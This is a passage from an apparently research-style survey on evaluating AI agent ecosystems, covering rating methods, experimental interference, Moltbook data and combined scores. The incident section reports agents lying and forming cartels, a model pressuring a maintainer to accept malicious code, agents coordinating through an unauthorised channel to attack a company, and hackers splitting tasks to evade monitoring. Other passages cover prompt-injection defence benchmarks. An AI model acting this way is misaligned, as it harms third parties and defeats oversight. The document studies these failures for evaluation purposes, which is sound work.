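Later tests pair language models with different models instead of with copies of themselves. Hayler, Chirra and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents*, used nine very small games. In one of them, Alice sees a cat or a dog, and Bob has to guess which. Both gain 10 if he is right and lose 10 if he is wrong. Alice can signal with a light for free, or pay 5 to remove a wall so that Bob can see the animal. They have not agreed on what the light means. If Bob is equally likely to read it either way, guessing from the signal yields 0 on average, while removing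 the wall always yields 5. (Each can also give up for a small reward.)

Most leading models used the light anyway. Gemini 3 Pro consistently turned it on for a cat, so it did well when paired with a copy of itself. But when GPT-5.2 played Bob in one game, it interpreted "on" as the natural signal for a dog. An evaluator who tested only pairs of Gemini agents would have missed this problem.

Newer models did not reliably do better. More reasoning made Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 choose the wall more often, but GPT-5.6 Sol chose it far less often than GPT-5.2 did. A short shared instruction to avoid arbitrary conventions led the agents to remove the wall consistently, but in other games it stopped them from forming useful conventions as they played. Hayler and colleagues tested mixed pairs of such agents in only a few of the games because of the cost.

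*Benchmarking Open-Ended Multi-Agent Coordination in Language Agents* (2026) tests 13 models in longer games, both in teams that share one model and in teams that mix models. It also includes a single-agent version of the game, which helps show whether low scores come from poor coordination or from the game's difficulty. Scores were lower in the multi-agent version.

### A table of every pairing

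Hidden partners are a small sample of those an agent could meet. A more thorough design pairs every agent with every other and records the results in a table. *Will Systems of LLM Agents Cooperate* (2025), for example, had language models write aggressive, cooperative and neutral strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Each pair of strategies then played 1,000 rounds, and in some matches each move had a 10% chance of being flipped.

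The table fixes the list of participants but not their proportions, so the evaluator can use the same results to calculate an agent's score for any mix of the listed agents, as in the example of A and B. But the number of combinations to test rises quickly with group size. A hundred agents form 4,950 pairs and 3.9 million groups of four, which a test of markets with four sellers would need. Each entry is also an estimate from a limited number of games, as *Multiagent Evaluation under Incomplete Information* (2019) points out.

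Even a complete table of results may not produce a ranking, because the results can be cyclic. Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues (2018), in *Re-evaluating Evaluation*, describe such a cycle among programs for the board game Go. One version of AlphaGo (A) beat another (B) in 70% of games, B always beat a program called Zen, and Zen beat A in 60%. Because Elo ratings can't represent a cycle, they wrongly predicted that B would beat A and that A would beat Zen.

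Balduzzi and colleagues propose *Nash averaging* for such cases. Take the three bargaining agents from the earlier Elo example:

| Win rate | against A | against B | against C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 75% | 25% |
| B | 25% | 50% | 75% |
| C | 75% | 25% | 50% |

1. Convert each win rate *p* into log-odds, ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)). A rate of 75% becomes +1.1, 25% becomes −1.1 and 50% becomes 0.
2. Imagine two players who each choose a mix of the three agents. A player's payoff is the average log-odds that an agent drawn from her mix beats one drawn from the other player's mix.
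3. Find a mix that no other mix can beat. All A is not such a mix, because C beats it. One third of each agent is, since every agent then has average log-odds of (0 + 1.1 − 1.1)/3 = 0 against it. If several mixes qualify, choose the most even one.
4. Score each agent by its average log-odds against this mix. All three get 0, so they tie.

A tie is the right result here, even if someone enters a second copy of C. A plain average over the four agents would then put B at +0.27 and A at −0.27, only because B now has two opponents it can beat. Nash averaging splits C's third of the mix between the two copies, so every score stays at 0. An operator therefore can't raise an agent's score by registering many copies of opponents that agent beats.

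The drawback of this protection is that Nash averaging ignores how common each agent is, even though a buyer should prefer A if 80% of the agents in a real market are copies of B. The method assumes that the opposition can choose the toughest mix of the listed agents, regardless of how many of each there are.

A small change in one win rate can also shift the scores sharply. Suppose A beats B in 82% of negotiations, B beats C in 82%, and A and C are almost evenly matched. If C wins slightly more than half of its negotiations with A, all three agents tie. If A wins slightly more than half, A beats everyone, the mix becomes all A, and B drops from joint first to a clear last, with log-odds of −1.5. Chance could easily cause this drop, because estimating a win rate near 50% to within one percentage point would take about 9,600 negotiations between A and C.

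*Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (2023) similarly notes that the method may judge agents on just a few tasks even when the evaluator has data on many more. The original method also applies only to two-sided contests in which one side's gain is the other's loss. That fits haggling over a price, but not choosing among trades that could benefit both sides. *Deviation Ratings* (2025) proposes a more general rating that copies can't distort, and notes that earlier extensions of Nash averaging lacked this guarantee.

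### Letting successful agents spread

Tables of results leave out how the population might respond to them. If A earns more than B, some operators of B will probably switch. The political scientist Robert Axelrod simulated this kind of change in his tournaments around 1980, which are the origin of population-based scoring. Researchers submitted computer programs for the repeated prisoner's dilemma, and each program played all the others. In a further "ecological" simulation, Axelrod made each program's share of the next generation depend on its score in the current one:

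$$x_i' = x_i \times \frac{s_i}{\bar{s}}$$

Here *x* is a program's share of the population, *s* is its average score against the current population, and *s̄* is the average score of the whole population. The share of a program that scores 10% above average therefore grows by 10%.

Suppose the population starts with equal numbers of three types. The trusting type always cooperates, the exploiting type always defects, and the reciprocating type starts by cooperating and then copies its partner's last move. Pairs play ten rounds at a time with the usual payoffs. Each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets 0.

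| Share of the population | Start | After 4 generations | After 10 generations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trusting | 33% | 20% | 13% |
| Exploiting | 33% | 41% | 21% |
| Reciprocating | 33% | 39% | 66% |

A ranking by average score would put the exploiting type first, with 2.5 points per round, ahead of the reciprocating type (2.3) and the trusting type (2.0). But the exploiting type depends on trusting partners for its success, and it drives them out. After four generations too few of them are left, and its own share begins to fall.

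Researchers have since run such simulations with language models. *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models* (2025) reports almost 32,000 decisions from seven tournaments that mixed classic strategies with models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. In one tournament, the researchers added an agent that acts at random in every phase to keep the population from settling. *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (2025) tracked three types of Kimi K2 agents. In one game, the same type tended to take over from almost any starting mix, so a forecast depends less on knowing today's population.

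Simulated growth holds the types and their results fixed and changes only their shares, so it fails when operators invent something new or agents learn. *CATArena* (2025) instead lets agents rewrite their code between tournament rounds. In competitive games where agents could see one another's code, weaker agents copied successful strategies and the population became more alike.

*α-Rank*, which Omidshafiei, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2019), in *α-Rank*, introduced, uses growth and decline to produce a ranking. For the three bargaining agents, it works like this:

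1. Start with a population of 50 individuals that all use A.
2. Let one individual switch to B or C, with equal probability.
3. Let individuals copy one another, with a preference for those that score higher, until the newcomer's type has either taken over or died out. The chance of a takeover is

$$\rho = \frac{1 - e^{-\alpha d}}{1 - e^{-m\alpha d}}$$

4. Repeat this for populations that all use B or all use C, and calculate what share of the time the population spends with each agent in the long run. These shares are the ranking.

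In the formula, *m* is the size of the population, *d* is the newcomer's payoff minus the payoff of the type it meets, and *α* sets how strongly individuals prefer to copy success. C wins 75% of its negotiations with A, so *d* is 0.75 − 0.25 = 0.5. With *α* at 0.1, C takes over a population of A in 5.3% of attempts, and B does so in 0.5%. A newcomer as good as A would succeed in 2%. The population tends to move from A to C, from C to B, and from B back to A. It spends a third of its time as each type, so α-Rank also produces a tie.

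The two methods can disagree if the cycle is uneven. Suppose C beats A in only 60% of negotiations and the other results stay the same. C now takes over a population of A in 3.1% of attempts, so A lasts longer. The population spends 48% of its time with A, 27% with B and 25% with C, so α-Rank puts A first. Nash averaging still gives a three-way tie, because every agent again scores 0 against the unbeatable mix, which is now 42% A, 16% B and 42% C.

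A's lead also depends on *α*. If *α* is large, almost any newcomer that wins more often than it loses takes over, and all three agents return to about a third each. Omidshafiei and colleagues base their ranking on large values. An evaluator who uses a smaller value has to report it, because the choice can change which agent ranks first.

α-Rank assumes that newcomers are rare, come at random from the list of known agents, and win or disappear before the next one arrives. That is a poor description of a registry where two-fifths of the servers can vanish within three days. But the method can handle more than two participants and trades in which both sides gain, and it can treat buyers' and sellers' agents as separate populations. *Ranking Joint Policies in Dynamic Games using Evolutionary Dynamics* (2025) uses it to rank combinations of strategies. Like Nash averaging, it can't account for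 an agent that is missing from the table.

### Repeated recalibration

Some newcomers will always be missing from the table, so the evaluator has to repeat her tests. Because ratings drift as the pool changes, she includes some of the same frozen agents, called *anchors*, each time so that she can compare the results. If ten anchors average 1,500 points in March and 1,560 in September, she subtracts 60 points from every September rating.

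The anchors also help to check the test itself. Their results against one another should stay the same, apart from random variation. If the results change by more than that, either the infrastructure has changed or one of the anchors was not frozen, perhaps because its developer updated the model behind it.

Anchors become less useful when newer agents are much better than they are. Suppose one agent beats the anchors in 99% of negotiations and another in 99.5%. Elo puts the two agents 121 points apart, although the first loses only one more negotiation in every 200. Newer agents may also have learned to exploit these particular anchors, and subtracting the same number of points from every rating can't correct for that.

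Combining old and new results in one rating hides changes in performance. Smith and colleagues also calculated Elo ratings over both phases of the Concordia contest. Megamind came fifth of the six finalists with 1,475 points, although it had placed first among the original partners and last in the final.

### Testing the worst case

If the evaluator has no idea how the population will change, she can report the lowest score an agent gets with any partner or mix. For the first pair of agents, A's lowest score is 2 and B's is 5, so B ranks higher, and she doesn't need to estimate how many partners are cooperative. Nash averaging uses similar reasoning to find the mix that does best against its toughest opposition.

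This design fixes only the list of possible partners, and the result depends on how hard the evaluator looks for bad ones. An agent's worst score can fall but never rise as the evaluator adds partners, so a careless evaluator will report better results than a thorough one. As with tests against adaptive attackers, a worst-case score therefore needs to be reported with the effort spent on the search.

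The worst case may also be too unlikely to be worth preparing for. The evaluator can limit the search to plausible mixes, say between 40% and 80% cooperative partners. A then scores at least 4.8 and B at least 5.4, so B still has the better worst case. She could instead measure how much a principal might lose by choosing the wrong agent. That loss is at most 0.6 points for A, when 40% of partners are cooperative, and up to 1.8 points for B, when 80% are, so A is the safer choice by this measure. A principal who can't survive a bad month should look at the lowest score, while one who makes many small purchases should probably care more about the possible loss from a wrong choice.

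### A protocol that combines the designs

The following protocol combines the six designs so that each makes up for some of the others' weaknesses. It is not an established standard. Reid and colleagues list multi-agent evaluation among the gaps in method that researchers and standards bodies still have to close.

The evaluator first freezes an anchor set, for example ten agents that she can store completely. They should include cooperative and exploitative agents, and some that beat one another in a cycle. She runs them against one another at the start of every round to check that the test has not changed.

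Next, she assembles a panel of, say, 20 current agents and keeps their details secret. Every three months she replaces five of them, and at each change she tests the same agents on both the old and new panels in the same week. Suppose the shopping agent scores 70 on the old panel and 64 on the new one. The new panel is 6 points harder for this agent. If an updated version scores 68 on the new panel three months later, it has improved by 4 points, although its published score has fallen from 70 to 68. This assumes that the 20 panel agents did not change during those three months, which the evaluator can ensure only for those she has stored.

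The evaluator plots scores against the population mix, marks the plausible range of mixes, and reports the worst score in that range. A full table of pairings is worth producing mainly when she suspects a cycle or wants to simulate which agents will spread.

Every result also needs a record of the date, each agent's model, instructions, tools and memory, and the versions of the protocols and test software. The Concordia organisers published the agents' code and labelled the platform release they used, 1.8.9. Anyone repeating the contest also needs the same language model, Gemma 2, which they can use because its weights are public.

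Finally, the evaluator gives each result an expiry date, which can be based on how fast earlier results changed. If two agents are 6 points apart and such gaps have changed by up to 2 points per month, the agents' order could reverse after three months, so the result should expire by then. A result should expire immediately if the developer changes the tested agent. Results that depend less on the other participants, such as whether an agent keeps to its spending limit, can expire later.

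The protocol can't cover an entirely new kind of participant in advance. If sellers' agents adopt a tactic that no anchor or panel member uses, the evaluator will not measure its effect until she adds such an agent to the panel, which could take up to three months. She can shorten this delay by watching the live market for unfamiliar behaviour and ending a result's validity early if she finds any.

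## How far do simulations, trials and live data support conclusions about real ecosystems?

An evaluator can simulate a market, run a trial with real people, collect data from a live platform, or investigate a past incident. The choice affects how much she can control, how closely the conditions resemble real use, and whether others can repeat her work.

| Evidence | Control | Realism | Repeatability | Who can obtain it |
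|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closed simulation | High: the researcher sets every agent, value and rule | Low: invented buyers, goods and stakes | High, while the models remain available | Anyone who can pay for the computation |
| Staged trial | Medium: the researcher chooses the participants, agents and rules | Medium: real preferences, but small stakes and selected people | Low, though researchers can re-run the agents' part | Organisations that can recruit participants |
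| Live platform | Low | High for that platform | Low, because the platform keeps changing | The operator in full, outsiders in part |
| Incident investigation | None over the event itself | High for that event | Very low | Whoever holds the logs |

Simulations help evaluators find causes because they can keep the market the same while the model changes. *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, Anderson's review for the Cooperative AI Foundation, gives an example from Vending-Bench Arena, a simulated business contest between agents. After Anthropic trained Claude to resist hostile agents, Claude lied, formed cartels and refused refunds in the contest. Anthropic attributed the behaviour to this training combined with some business-specific training, and the behaviour disappeared when it left both out of Opus 4.8. This isn't proof, because one model differs from the next in many ways.

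Different kinds of evidence are more convincing together than several studies of one kind. For example, the advantage of first offers in Magentic Marketplace could come from its simulated search tool. If the logs of a real marketplace contained the same pattern, that explanation would be much less likely. Researchers can also combine two kinds of evidence in one study, as Anthropic did in Project Swap when it re-ran a trial with different agents.

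### A benchmark without strangers

*Security Evaluation Benchmark for AI Agents*, a draft from July 2026, shows how repeatability can conflict with realism. It proposes 55 metrics for testing an agent's security. Han, Chen and colleagues (2026) at China Mobile wrote it for a working group of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops technical standards for the internet. It is not a standard, and it expires on 6 January 2027.

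The draft does cover interaction. It counts messages from other agents as inputs, and it includes tests of whether agents collude through a shared memory, whether a false conclusion spreads through a shared knowledge base, and whether one faulty agent causes others to fail. However, it limits standardised tests to inputs that an evaluator can control and reproduce, and excludes external network data that nobody can trace or reproduce. It also requires the test environment to be physically separate from systems in use.

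Both rules are sensible, because two laboratories could not compare their results if each agent had received different messages from strangers, and a test attack on a live system could harm people. But messages from untraceable strangers are what distinguish an open network from a closed one. Suppose 70% of the messages a shopping agent receives are of kinds that a laboratory can reproduce, and the agent handles 98% of those safely but only 90% of the rest. The benchmark score would be 98%, while the rate in use would be 95.6%, and adding more test cases of the same kinds would not reveal the difference.

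An evaluator could narrow this gap by recording messages from the live network and replaying them in the laboratory. The same messages can be reproduced in each test even if their senders remain unknown. But if the agent under test asks a sender a question that the original agent did not ask, the recording will contain no reply, and the evaluator will have to invent one.

### A gain that disappears when everyone has it

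Experiments in a live market can also mislead, even though every participant is real. Suppose 200 booking agents each want one of 100 slots. When all the agents are the same, upgraded or not, each has a 50% chance. If the evaluator upgrades a random half, the upgraded agents get 60 slots and the others get 40.

| | Upgraded agents | Other agents |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody upgraded | – | 50% |
| Half upgraded | 60% | 40% |
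| Everyone upgraded | 50% | – |

The upgrade appears to raise an agent's chance of a slot by 20 percentage points. Yet if all 200 agents upgrade, there are still only 100 slots, and nobody gains. The apparent gain is misleading because of *interference*, the effect of one participant's treatment on another participant's outcome. The upgraded agents took ten slots from the comparison group, so those slots count twice in the gap between the groups.

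The 20-point difference is still useful to a principal whose competitors are evenly split, because upgrading would raise her own chance of getting a slot from about 40% to about 60%. It is the wrong figure for a marketplace operator deciding whether to upgrade everyone. If the upgrade costs €1 per agent, the 200 principals together pay €200 and get the same number of slots as before, even though each had a good reason to pay.

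Interference can also hide a benefit. Suppose the upgrade makes agents report fraudulent sellers to a public list that every agent reads. Fraud falls from 10% of purchases to 5% for both upgraded and ordinary agents. Comparing the two groups shows no difference, even though the upgrade halved fraud.

### Randomising markets or days

One remedy is to randomise whole markets. The evaluator takes 20 separate booking markets, upgrades every agent in ten chosen at random and none in the other ten, and compares the two groups. In the slot example, she would correctly find no gain.

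This costs statistical precision, because agents in the same market have similar outcomes. Say each market has 200 agents, and the prices that any two agents in a market pay have a correlation of 0.05. The number of independent observations that the 4,000 agents are worth is

$$\frac{4{,}000}{1 + (200-1) \times 0.05} \approx 365$$

The method also requires the markets to be separate. If agents that fail to get a slot in one market try another, interference returns.

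Another remedy is to randomise time periods, so that every agent in a market uses the upgrade in some weeks and none do in others. This needs only one market, but effects can carry over from one period to the next. Sellers who learned to resist the upgraded agents in one week will remember it in the next. If they take two days to readjust, the evaluator can discard the first two days of each week, losing 29% of the data. She also needs many weeks, and the population may change before she has finished.

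A two-sided platform can also choose which side to randomise. *Experimental Design in Two-Sided Platforms* (Johari, Li and colleagues, 2022) uses a mathematical model to compare the two options. When customers are scarce and listings plentiful, randomising customers gives an unbiased result, because customers rarely compete for the same listing. When listings are scarce, the platform should randomise listings instead. Slots are scarce in the booking example, so the platform should have randomised slots rather than the agents that want them.

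The same paper proposes randomly selecting both customers and listings, and applying the change only when a selected customer meets a selected listing. Suitable versions of this design are unbiased when either side is very scarce, and have fairly little bias between those extremes. An evaluator might similarly have selected agents use a new bargaining method only with selected sellers. This would be difficult for a change that affects everything an agent does, such as a new memory.

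All these remedies need someone who can decide which participants get the change. A marketplace operator can decide this for the marketplace's own features. In an open environment, nobody can make other people's agents upgrade or delay upgrading, so evaluators mostly have to study changes that they didn't arrange.

### Who was on Moltbook?

Moltbook, a discussion forum that opened in late January 2026, is the best-studied live population of agents. Its agents mostly post and comment rather than trade, but its figures show how much a conclusion can depend on what counts as a participant.

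The figure of about 17,000 human principals comes from a table of owners in Moltbook's database. *Hacking Moltbook*, by the cloud security company Wiz, describes how the company's researchers found a security flaw that let anyone read and change the entire database. Dividing the 1.5 million registered agents that Moltbook reported by the number of owners gives the average of 88 agents per owner. Wiz did not publish how many agents each owner had, so a typical owner may have had only one.

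Luo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Transfer in AI Agents*, collected every post they could retrieve on 2 February. Moltbook then displayed about 1.6 million agents, but only 20,894 had ever posted, and 17,745 of those had a link to an owner's account on X. If these owners were mostly the people in the Wiz table, there were only about 1.2 posting agents per owner. Nobody has matched the two lists, so this is a guess, but it suggests that the ratio of 88 agents per owner is largely due to unused registrations.

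Luo and colleagues attribute the unused agents to owners who never activated the agent Moltbook created for them at registration. That can't be the whole explanation, since it would give one agent per owner. Mass registration is more likely. Wiz found no limit on how fast one person could create agents, and its researcher Gal Nagli told Nolan (2026), in *Moltbook, the viral social media site for AI bots*, that he could register a million in minutes. Neowin's *Moltbook had an exposed database with over 20000 emails* reports that more than 400,000 accounts were created this way. If that is right and Moltbook still counted them, more than a quarter of the 1.5 million agents came from one researcher's test.

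Any average per agent therefore depends on the denominator. Luo and colleagues retrieved 86,497 posts:

| Counted as participants | Number | Posts per participant |
|---|---|---|
| Registered agents | about 1,600,000 | 0.05 |
| Agents that had posted | 20,894 | 4.1 |
| Known owners | about 17,000 | 5.1 |

An evaluator could use the same data to describe Moltbook as almost silent or fairly busy, depending on which agents they count. That choice also affects how common a risk appears. Luo and colleagues studied 10,659 agents that had posted and whose owners were active on X. They found that 34.6% of these agents, or about 3,700, had revealed sensitive information about their owners, such as health or money problems. Those 3,700 are only 0.2% of all registered agents, a figure that would make a common problem look negligible.

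Even the counts of active agents on Moltbook differ between studies. *Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (2026), from February, counted about 185,000 agents that had posted or commented. *The Platform Is Mostly Not a Platform* (2026) found 175,036 in data running to 29 March. The later count should be higher, so at least one of them is probably incomplete. The platform's interface limited how many comments researchers could retrieve at a time, which may explain part of the difference.

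### How much did people direct?

People can write the files that set an agent's personality and posting rules, tell it to write a particular post, or post under its name themselves. According to *When Agents Talk* (2026), people also bypassed Moltbook's checks on agents to run spam campaigns. Wiz found that a person could publish an "agent" post with a simple web request.

In *The Moltbook Illusion*, Li (2026) used the timing of posts to try to separate human direction from automatic activity. The OpenClaw software behind the agents activates them at regular intervals, so regular posting suggests an agent running on its own schedule, and irregular posting suggests a person prompting it. For each agent, Li divided the standard deviation of the gaps between posts by the average gap. Li classified agents as autonomous if the result was below 0.5 and as human-influenced if it was above 1. Of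 the 9,838 agents with at least five posts, 15.3% were autonomous by this measure, 54.8% were human-influenced and the rest were unclear.

These percentages leave out the 82% of posting agents with fewer than five posts. The human-influenced group is therefore 54.8% of the agents Li could classify, but less than 10% of all agents that posted.

Timing is also a weak sign of human direction. An agent that wakes every four hours and posts at random after a quarter of its checks scores 0.87 on Li's measure of irregular timing, so the method classes it as unclear, although nobody prompted it. An agent that posts every four hours for ten intervals and then every half hour for 80 intervals scores 1.24, which the method classes as human-influenced. This change of schedule is plausible, because Li takes the platform's instructions to require at least four hours between checks, while another study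 quotes a version that gives 30 minutes. Conversely, a spammer using a script that posts every ten minutes would look autonomous.

Li did not already know how far humans were involved in any of the agents' activity, and relied mainly on a shutdown for validation. After the security breach, owners had to reconnect their agents by hand. Of the agents that posted in the first six hours after the restart, 87.7% had irregular timing, and Li interprets this as people returning first. But Li also attributes a rise in regular posting after the restart to scheduled agents returning before their operators, which is the opposite order. Li gives the length of the shutdown as 44 hours, but the reported start and end times are 68 hours apart. These problems make the validation hard to rely on.

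*The Platform Is Mostly Not a Platform* acknowledges that its data cannot distinguish an autonomous agent from one that a person directs or operates, so the share of activity that people directed is unknown. The distinction may not be sharp. Luo and colleagues compared agents' posts with their owners' posts on X and found that agents resembled their owners more than they resembled randomly selected users. This held even for agents without a public description, but the researchers could not see the agents' private instruction files, which might explain part of the resemblance.

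Moltbook's operator also directed the agents. *Form Without Function* (Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.3 million posts and 6.7 million comments from 40 days. Agents regularly downloaded a checklist from the platform and carried it out. The researchers used archived copies to identify six changes to the platform's instructions. Agents ignored advice such as upvoting good posts until it became a step in the checklist, while a hard limit on posting changed their behaviour at once.

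These changes could be mistaken for changes in the agents. Comments peaked at 2.2 million in one day in early February. About a week later they were below 10,000 per day, while new posts rose to almost 149,000. Zerhoudi and colleagues trace both shifts, and a halving of daily posts in March, to changes in the instructions.

But other things changed at the same time. Li found that four accounts, probably run by one operator, wrote 32% of the comments in a small early sample, nearly all of them on 5 February. Those comments make up only about 3.4% of the 3.86 million posted during the two weeks Li studied, so they can't explain most of the peak. They do show why a before-and-after comparison is weaker evidence than a randomised experiment.

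### What investigations find

Incident investigators can examine records that outside observers of a platform never see, including agents' written reasoning. Anderson reviews three prominent cases. In one, which Anthropic disclosed in November 2025, hackers divided a spying campaign into harmless-looking tasks and gave them to separate Claude agents. Anthropic's monitoring failed because no single task looked suspicious. The case shows evaluators that a monitor has to look at related tasks together.

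In the second case, Mythos 5, an Anthropic model that the UK AI Security Institute was testing, pressured the maintainer of an open-source project to accept malicious code. The test was meant to study one agent at a time, but copies of the model coordinated across separate runs through public code repositories and used accounts that other copies had created. Because of this interference, the runs were not independent, and 50 of them would contain less information than 50 independent trials.

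In the third case, OpenAI agents undergoing a security evaluation coordinated through an unauthorised channel and attacked the company Hugging Face. Their written reasoning sometimes mentioned what other agents were doing. But Anderson notes that they may have found the channel only because they were already trying to cheat, so it's unclear how much they influenced one another.

These three cases are not a random sample, because two took place during tests by organisations that keep detailed records and a model developer discovered the third among its own users. They exclude failures that nobody noticed, failures that companies kept private, and failures of agents on private computers whose owners keep no logs. None of the three was a dispute between two ordinary businesses' agents, but that doesn't mean such disputes are rare.

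Selecting cases by their outcome also hides how often the same conditions are harmless. Suppose 1,000 groups of agents discover an unauthorised channel, and 990 exchange harmless tips while ten attack someone. Investigators who study only the ten attacks will find the channel every time. They can't tell that only 1% of groups with a channel attacked anyone, or whether groups without one attacked just as often.

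A rise in reported incidents may mean that agents have become more dangerous, that there are more of them, or that companies disclose more. To tell these apart, investigators would need a random sample of ordinary logs and a count of all the agents in use.

### Nobody can see the whole population

No one has such a count. Wiz could produce its figure for Moltbook only because the platform's database was exposed. That figure covers only one platform, and outsiders can't repeat the count because Moltbook secured the database within hours.

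Every party sees a different part of the population. A model developer can monitor requests to its own models, but not agents that run on competitors' models or on downloaded models. A marketplace has records of its own trades, but not of deals that agents complete elsewhere. A payment company sees amounts and accounts, but not whether the goods arrived or what agents discussed when no payment was involved. A registry lists agents, but not which ones are active.

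Some uses of agents leave hardly any record. Reid and colleagues point out that consumers can start using an agent without the approval a company would require, so there may be no paperwork. Agents inside a company can also affect one another through shared documents and calendars, even when nobody meant to connect them. Reid and colleagues' own account of industry practice is based on consultations, for which they thank ten people.

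Combining partial lists could help. If 1,000 agents appear in a registry, 800 appear in a payment company's records and 200 appear in both, an evaluator can estimate the population as

$$\frac{1{,}000 \times 800}{200} = 4{,}000$$

Biologists use this method to count animals by catching, marking and releasing them, then catching a second sample. It assumes that appearing on one list doesn't affect the chance of appearing on the other. That assumption probably fails for agents, because an operator who registers an agent is also more likely to let it make payments. The lists then overlap too much, which makes the estimate too low.

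The evaluator would also have to recognise the same agent on both lists, which is difficult without a common system of identities. Payment companies have good reasons not to share customers' records, and combining those records with other data would make it easier to find out what a person's agent had bought. Even perfect matching would leave out agents that never register or pay.

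## Should the measures be combined into one score?

Measuring security, economic viability and accountability may produce dozens of results in different units. A single score would be much easier to use, whether by a camera shop choosing which of three marketplaces to join, a regulator with a few inspectors and hundreds of platforms, or anyone comparing this year's market with last year's.

Transparency is a better argument for a combined score than convenience. The shop trades security against cost whenever it picks a marketplace, whether or not anyone publishes a formula. A published formula at least lets other people see the trade, criticise it and try different weights.

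The alternative is a *profile*, which reports each dimension separately. Its defenders object that a single score adds up different kinds of quantities and depends on value judgements that readers rarely notice. They also argue that an operator can raise the score by improving whatever is easiest to improve.

### The same scores, three different winners

Suppose the evaluator scores three ecosystems from 0 to 100 on each dimension and combines the scores in three ways:

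| Ecosystem | Security | Economy | Accountability | Plain average | Security 0.6, others 0.2 each | Worst dimension |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 80 | 20 | 63.3 | **74** | 20 |
| B | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 | **60** |
| C | 50 | 95 | 55 | **66.7** | 60 | 50 |

Each ecosystem wins once. No ecosystem is at least as good as another on every dimension, so the measurements alone can't rank them.

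The plain average counts a point the same on every dimension. If A's accountability score fell from 20 to 0 and its economy score rose by 20, its average would stay the same, even though nobody would then answer for any harm. With a weight of 0.6 for security, one point of security counts as much as three points of accountability, so A's 40-point lead over C in security outweighs C's leads in the other two dimensions.

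If only the lowest-scoring dimension counts, a high score on one dimension can't make up for a low score on another. That protects people from an ecosystem with almost no accountability, but it also means A's security could fall from 90 to 20 without changing its overall score.

A compromise is to multiply the three scores and take the cube root, which gives 63.9 for C, 60 for B and 52.4 for A. An extra point then raises the combined score more when it is added to a low score. For A, one more point of accountability raises the combined score as much as about 4.5 more points of security.

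The evaluator should report how far the weights can move before the winner changes. A overtakes C once security has more than about 38% of the weight, if economy and accountability split the rest equally. Few people could justify giving security 33% rather than 39%, yet that choice determines whether C or A wins. B can win a weighted average only if economy has less than about 18% of the weight.

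Sometimes the choice of weights hardly matters. In EmbodiedGovBench, the robot system with a governance filter scored at least as high as its rivals on all four parts of the governance score, so it ranks first or joint first under any set of weights. Adding task success as a fifth part would change the winner only if task success had more than half of the weight.

### A scale is also a weight

Combining the measures requires converting days, euros and percentages into scores, and the choice of conversion can also decide the ranking. Suppose the accountability score measures how long buyers wait for redress, with 100 points for no wait and 0 points for a wait of 100 days. On this scale, A's buyers wait 80 days, B's 40 and C's 45.

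If the evaluator instead gives 0 points for a 200-day wait, the accountability scores become 60, 80 and 77.5. The plain average then puts A first with 76.7, ahead of C with 74.2, even though buyers wait just as long as before. The longer scale halves the differences between accountability scores, which affects the ranking in the same way as halving the weight of accountability.

Researchers who test defences for single agents already use combined scores. *AgentSys* (2026) multiplies the share of tasks an agent completes without an attack by the share of attacks it resists. The table applies this formula to its published results on AgentDojo, a benchmark for prompt injection, and adds a plain average:

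| Defence | Tasks completed | Attacks resisted | Product | Plain average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentSys | 64.4% | 99.2% | 63.9 | 81.8 |
| Spotlighting | 59.9% | 64.8% | 38.8 | 62.3 |
| ProtectAI | 40.6% | 93.2% | 37.9 | 66.9 |
| CaMeL | 30.0% | 100% | 30.0 | 65.0 |

AgentSys ranks first by both the product and the average, but Spotlighting drops from second place by the product to last place by the average. CaMeL stopped every attack but ranks last by the product. A bank might still prefer it for large transfers, since an unfinished transfer costs far less than a stolen one.

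A combined score needs more scrutiny when researchers use it to rank their own work. *ATrust* (2026) combines security and usefulness in one index, and reports that its own defence did best in seven of ten benchmark-model pairs. That result may be fair, but readers need the separate security and usefulness scores to judge it.

Combining results from separate studies is harder still. *A Survey on Agentic Security* (2025) found that studies most often discussed the overhead of a defence only in qualitative or theoretical terms. Those that gave figures had tested different systems on different workloads, so the survey did not rank them.

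### What security costs in cooperation

Weights matter most when improving one dimension makes another worse. *Multi-Agent Security Tax* (Peigné, Kniejski et al., 2025) measured such a trade-off in a simulated chemistry laboratory with seven AI agents, including a project manager. After the agents had started a research task, the researchers sent one of them a malicious instruction designed to spread through the group and lead the agents to destroy the laboratory.

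*System robustness* was the share of runs in which the laboratory survived. The researchers tested five OpenAI models with no defence and with four defences, and ran 36 simulations for each combination. In a separate experiment, they measured *cooperation* as the share of harmless but unusual instructions that agents followed. They gave six such instructions to each of 30 agents from earlier simulations, which kept their message histories.

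Two of the defences were general safety instructions, and the other two were false memories of having handled a malicious message safely. In each pair, one defence only encouraged the agent to refuse, and the other also encouraged it to stop the message from spreading.

| Defence | Robustness | Cooperation |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76.7% | 87.1% |
| Instructions to refuse | 87.2% | 52.3% |
| Instructions to refuse and stop the spread | 87.8% | 60.7% |
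| Memory of refusing | 83.3% | 87.5% |
| Memory of refusing and stopping the spread | 90.0% | 87.6% |

The instructions raised robustness by about 11 points but lowered cooperation by 26 to 35. The memories did not measurably lower cooperation, and one of them had the highest average robustness, although its lead over the instructions is small enough to be due to chance. So the loss of cooperation (the "tax") depended on the kind of defence. An evaluator who measured only robustness would have rated three of the four defences as almost equal.

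An unweighted average of robustness and cooperation would rank both sets of instructions below no defence. The better set scores higher than no defence only if robustness gets more than about 70% of the weight. That weighting is easy to justify when a failure destroys a laboratory, but not when it costs a buyer €5.

The averages also hide large differences between models. With instructions to stop the spread, the August 2024 version of GPT-4o improved from 81% to 100% on robustness but fell from 92% to 17% on cooperation. GPT-3.5 Turbo got worse on both measures.

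Refusing unusual requests is a doubtful measure of poor cooperation, especially in an open ecosystem, where refusing may be sensible. Peigné and colleagues acknowledge that this measure may not reflect how well agents work together, and suggest measuring what the whole system achieves. Their results also come from simple attacks, a single setting and models now at least two years old.

### Does the cost persist in later tests?

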